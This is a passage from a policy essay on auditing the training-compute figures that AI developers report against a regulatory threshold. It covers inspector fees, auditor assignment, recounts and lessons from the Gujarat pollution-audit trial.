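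Its costs would be modest for companies of this size. Suppose a dozen engineers and their equipment cost $10 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally. Each would pay $1.25 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $144 million cost of the earlier training run on 30,000 chips.

Lawmakers would need to set a fee that does not bias the compute count. A fee that rose with training compute would give developers another reason to underreport it and inspectors a reason to overcount it. A flat fee could also bias the count if only developers above the threshold paid, because the inspectors' budget would grow with each developer they placed above it. Charging every company above half the threshold would largely remove that incentive, since a decision close to the threshold would not change who paid.

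Hiring inspectors would be harder than raising the money. They would need to understand large chip clusters, and the developers they inspected could offer them much higher salaries. Weil's doubts about government expertise matter less for counting computing operations than for judging safety. Independence could be the greater problem, because developers that cannot dismiss inspectors can still ask politicians to weaken the inspectors' powers.

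The fate of the Franken amendment shows how easily this can happen. The week of the SEC's 2013 meeting, the US House voted on a bill that would require the SEC to do more cost-benefit analysis before making rules. Dayen thought the bill would slow the agency further and give companies new grounds to sue it. Fees fixed in statute would protect an inspector from yearly budget cuts, but legislators could still change the statute.

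Public inspectors could also defend their own mistakes, especially if admitting one would embarrass the government, so they would need back-checks as much as private auditors do. A university laboratory could repeat some of their calculations and send the results to a court or the legislature as well as to the inspectors.

Private firms could also do the first count, with public inspectors checking the auditors. The United States did something similar for company accounts in 2002, when Congress created a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that it decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. But companies still hire their own auditors, so this kind of oversight does not remove the client's influence over the auditor.

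### Changes that leave the developer paying

A law could adopt most of the Gujarat arrangement without moving the cost to taxpayers. The developer would pay a set fee into a fund before the audit. The regulator would draw an auditor from a public list and pay it from the fund, regardless of its findings. Illinois already bans payment that depends on the audit's result, so the state would mainly need to stop developers from choosing their auditors.

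Paying the auditor in advance would achieve much less on its own. Duflo and colleagues recall that a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and rating agencies required payment up front. Issuers could still take their next deal to another agency.

The fee would also have to cover the work. Auditors in Gujarat had been competing at prices below the cost of taking the readings, and the trial nearly doubled what they received. A regulator could base the fee for a compute audit on the number of days engineers need to examine the logs and invoices. A three-year assignment would spread the effort of learning a developer's systems over several audits. The developer should be able to end it early only for a reason the regulator accepts, such as a leak of secrets.

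Assigning auditors and recounting their figures would support each other. In the earlier example, where honesty costs an auditor an expected $2 million in future fees, leniency pays if the chance of detection is below 10 percent. Recounting one figure in five would raise that chance to 20 percent if every recount of a lenient figure exposed it. If only 40 percent did, the chance would be 8 percent and leniency would still pay.

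Assignment removes the $2 million gain, because the developer no longer decides whether to renew the contract. The auditor then has little to gain from leniency unless the developer offers it something else, such as a bribe or a future job. Recounts make those offers riskier to accept.

Recounting every figure near the threshold and a random selection of the others would make it risky to report a false figure at any level below the threshold. Gujarat's auditors placed many of their false readings just below the pollution limit, but if regulators recounted only figures just below the compute threshold, auditors would soon learn to report lower ones. A developer that used 1.04 × 10^26 operations could seek a certificate for 0.8 × 10^26 instead of 0.98 × 10^26, although the larger lie would be harder to support with records.

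The regulator could also tie part of the auditor's fee to accuracy. It could hold back $200,000 of a $1 million fee until the recount and release it if the two figures matched within an agreed margin. The second auditor should not see the first figure before finishing, because it could then save itself work by confirming that figure. Even then, the two auditors might agree because both had left out the same synthetic data, so the regulator would have to fix the counting rules in advance and occasionally check the raw records itself.

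If developers had to keep their logs for several years, a regulator that found a false certificate through a recount could also re-examine the auditor's earlier ones. An auditor that had issued several lenient certificates would then risk exposing all of them each time it issued another.

Developers would still pay for everything. If audits of eight developers cost $1 million each and the regulator recounted half of them at $600,000 each, the total would be $10.4 million, or $1.3 million per developer. That is close to the cost of the public inspectors in the earlier example, so price gives little reason to prefer either option.

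These changes would still miss a developer that claims to be below the threshold and never applies for an audit. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year, with or without the new arrangement. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were more likely not to submit one. A compute law could require every company above half the threshold to pay the fee and accept an assigned auditor. A developer that reported 0.97 × 10^26 operations would then get the same check as one that reported 1.03 × 10^26.
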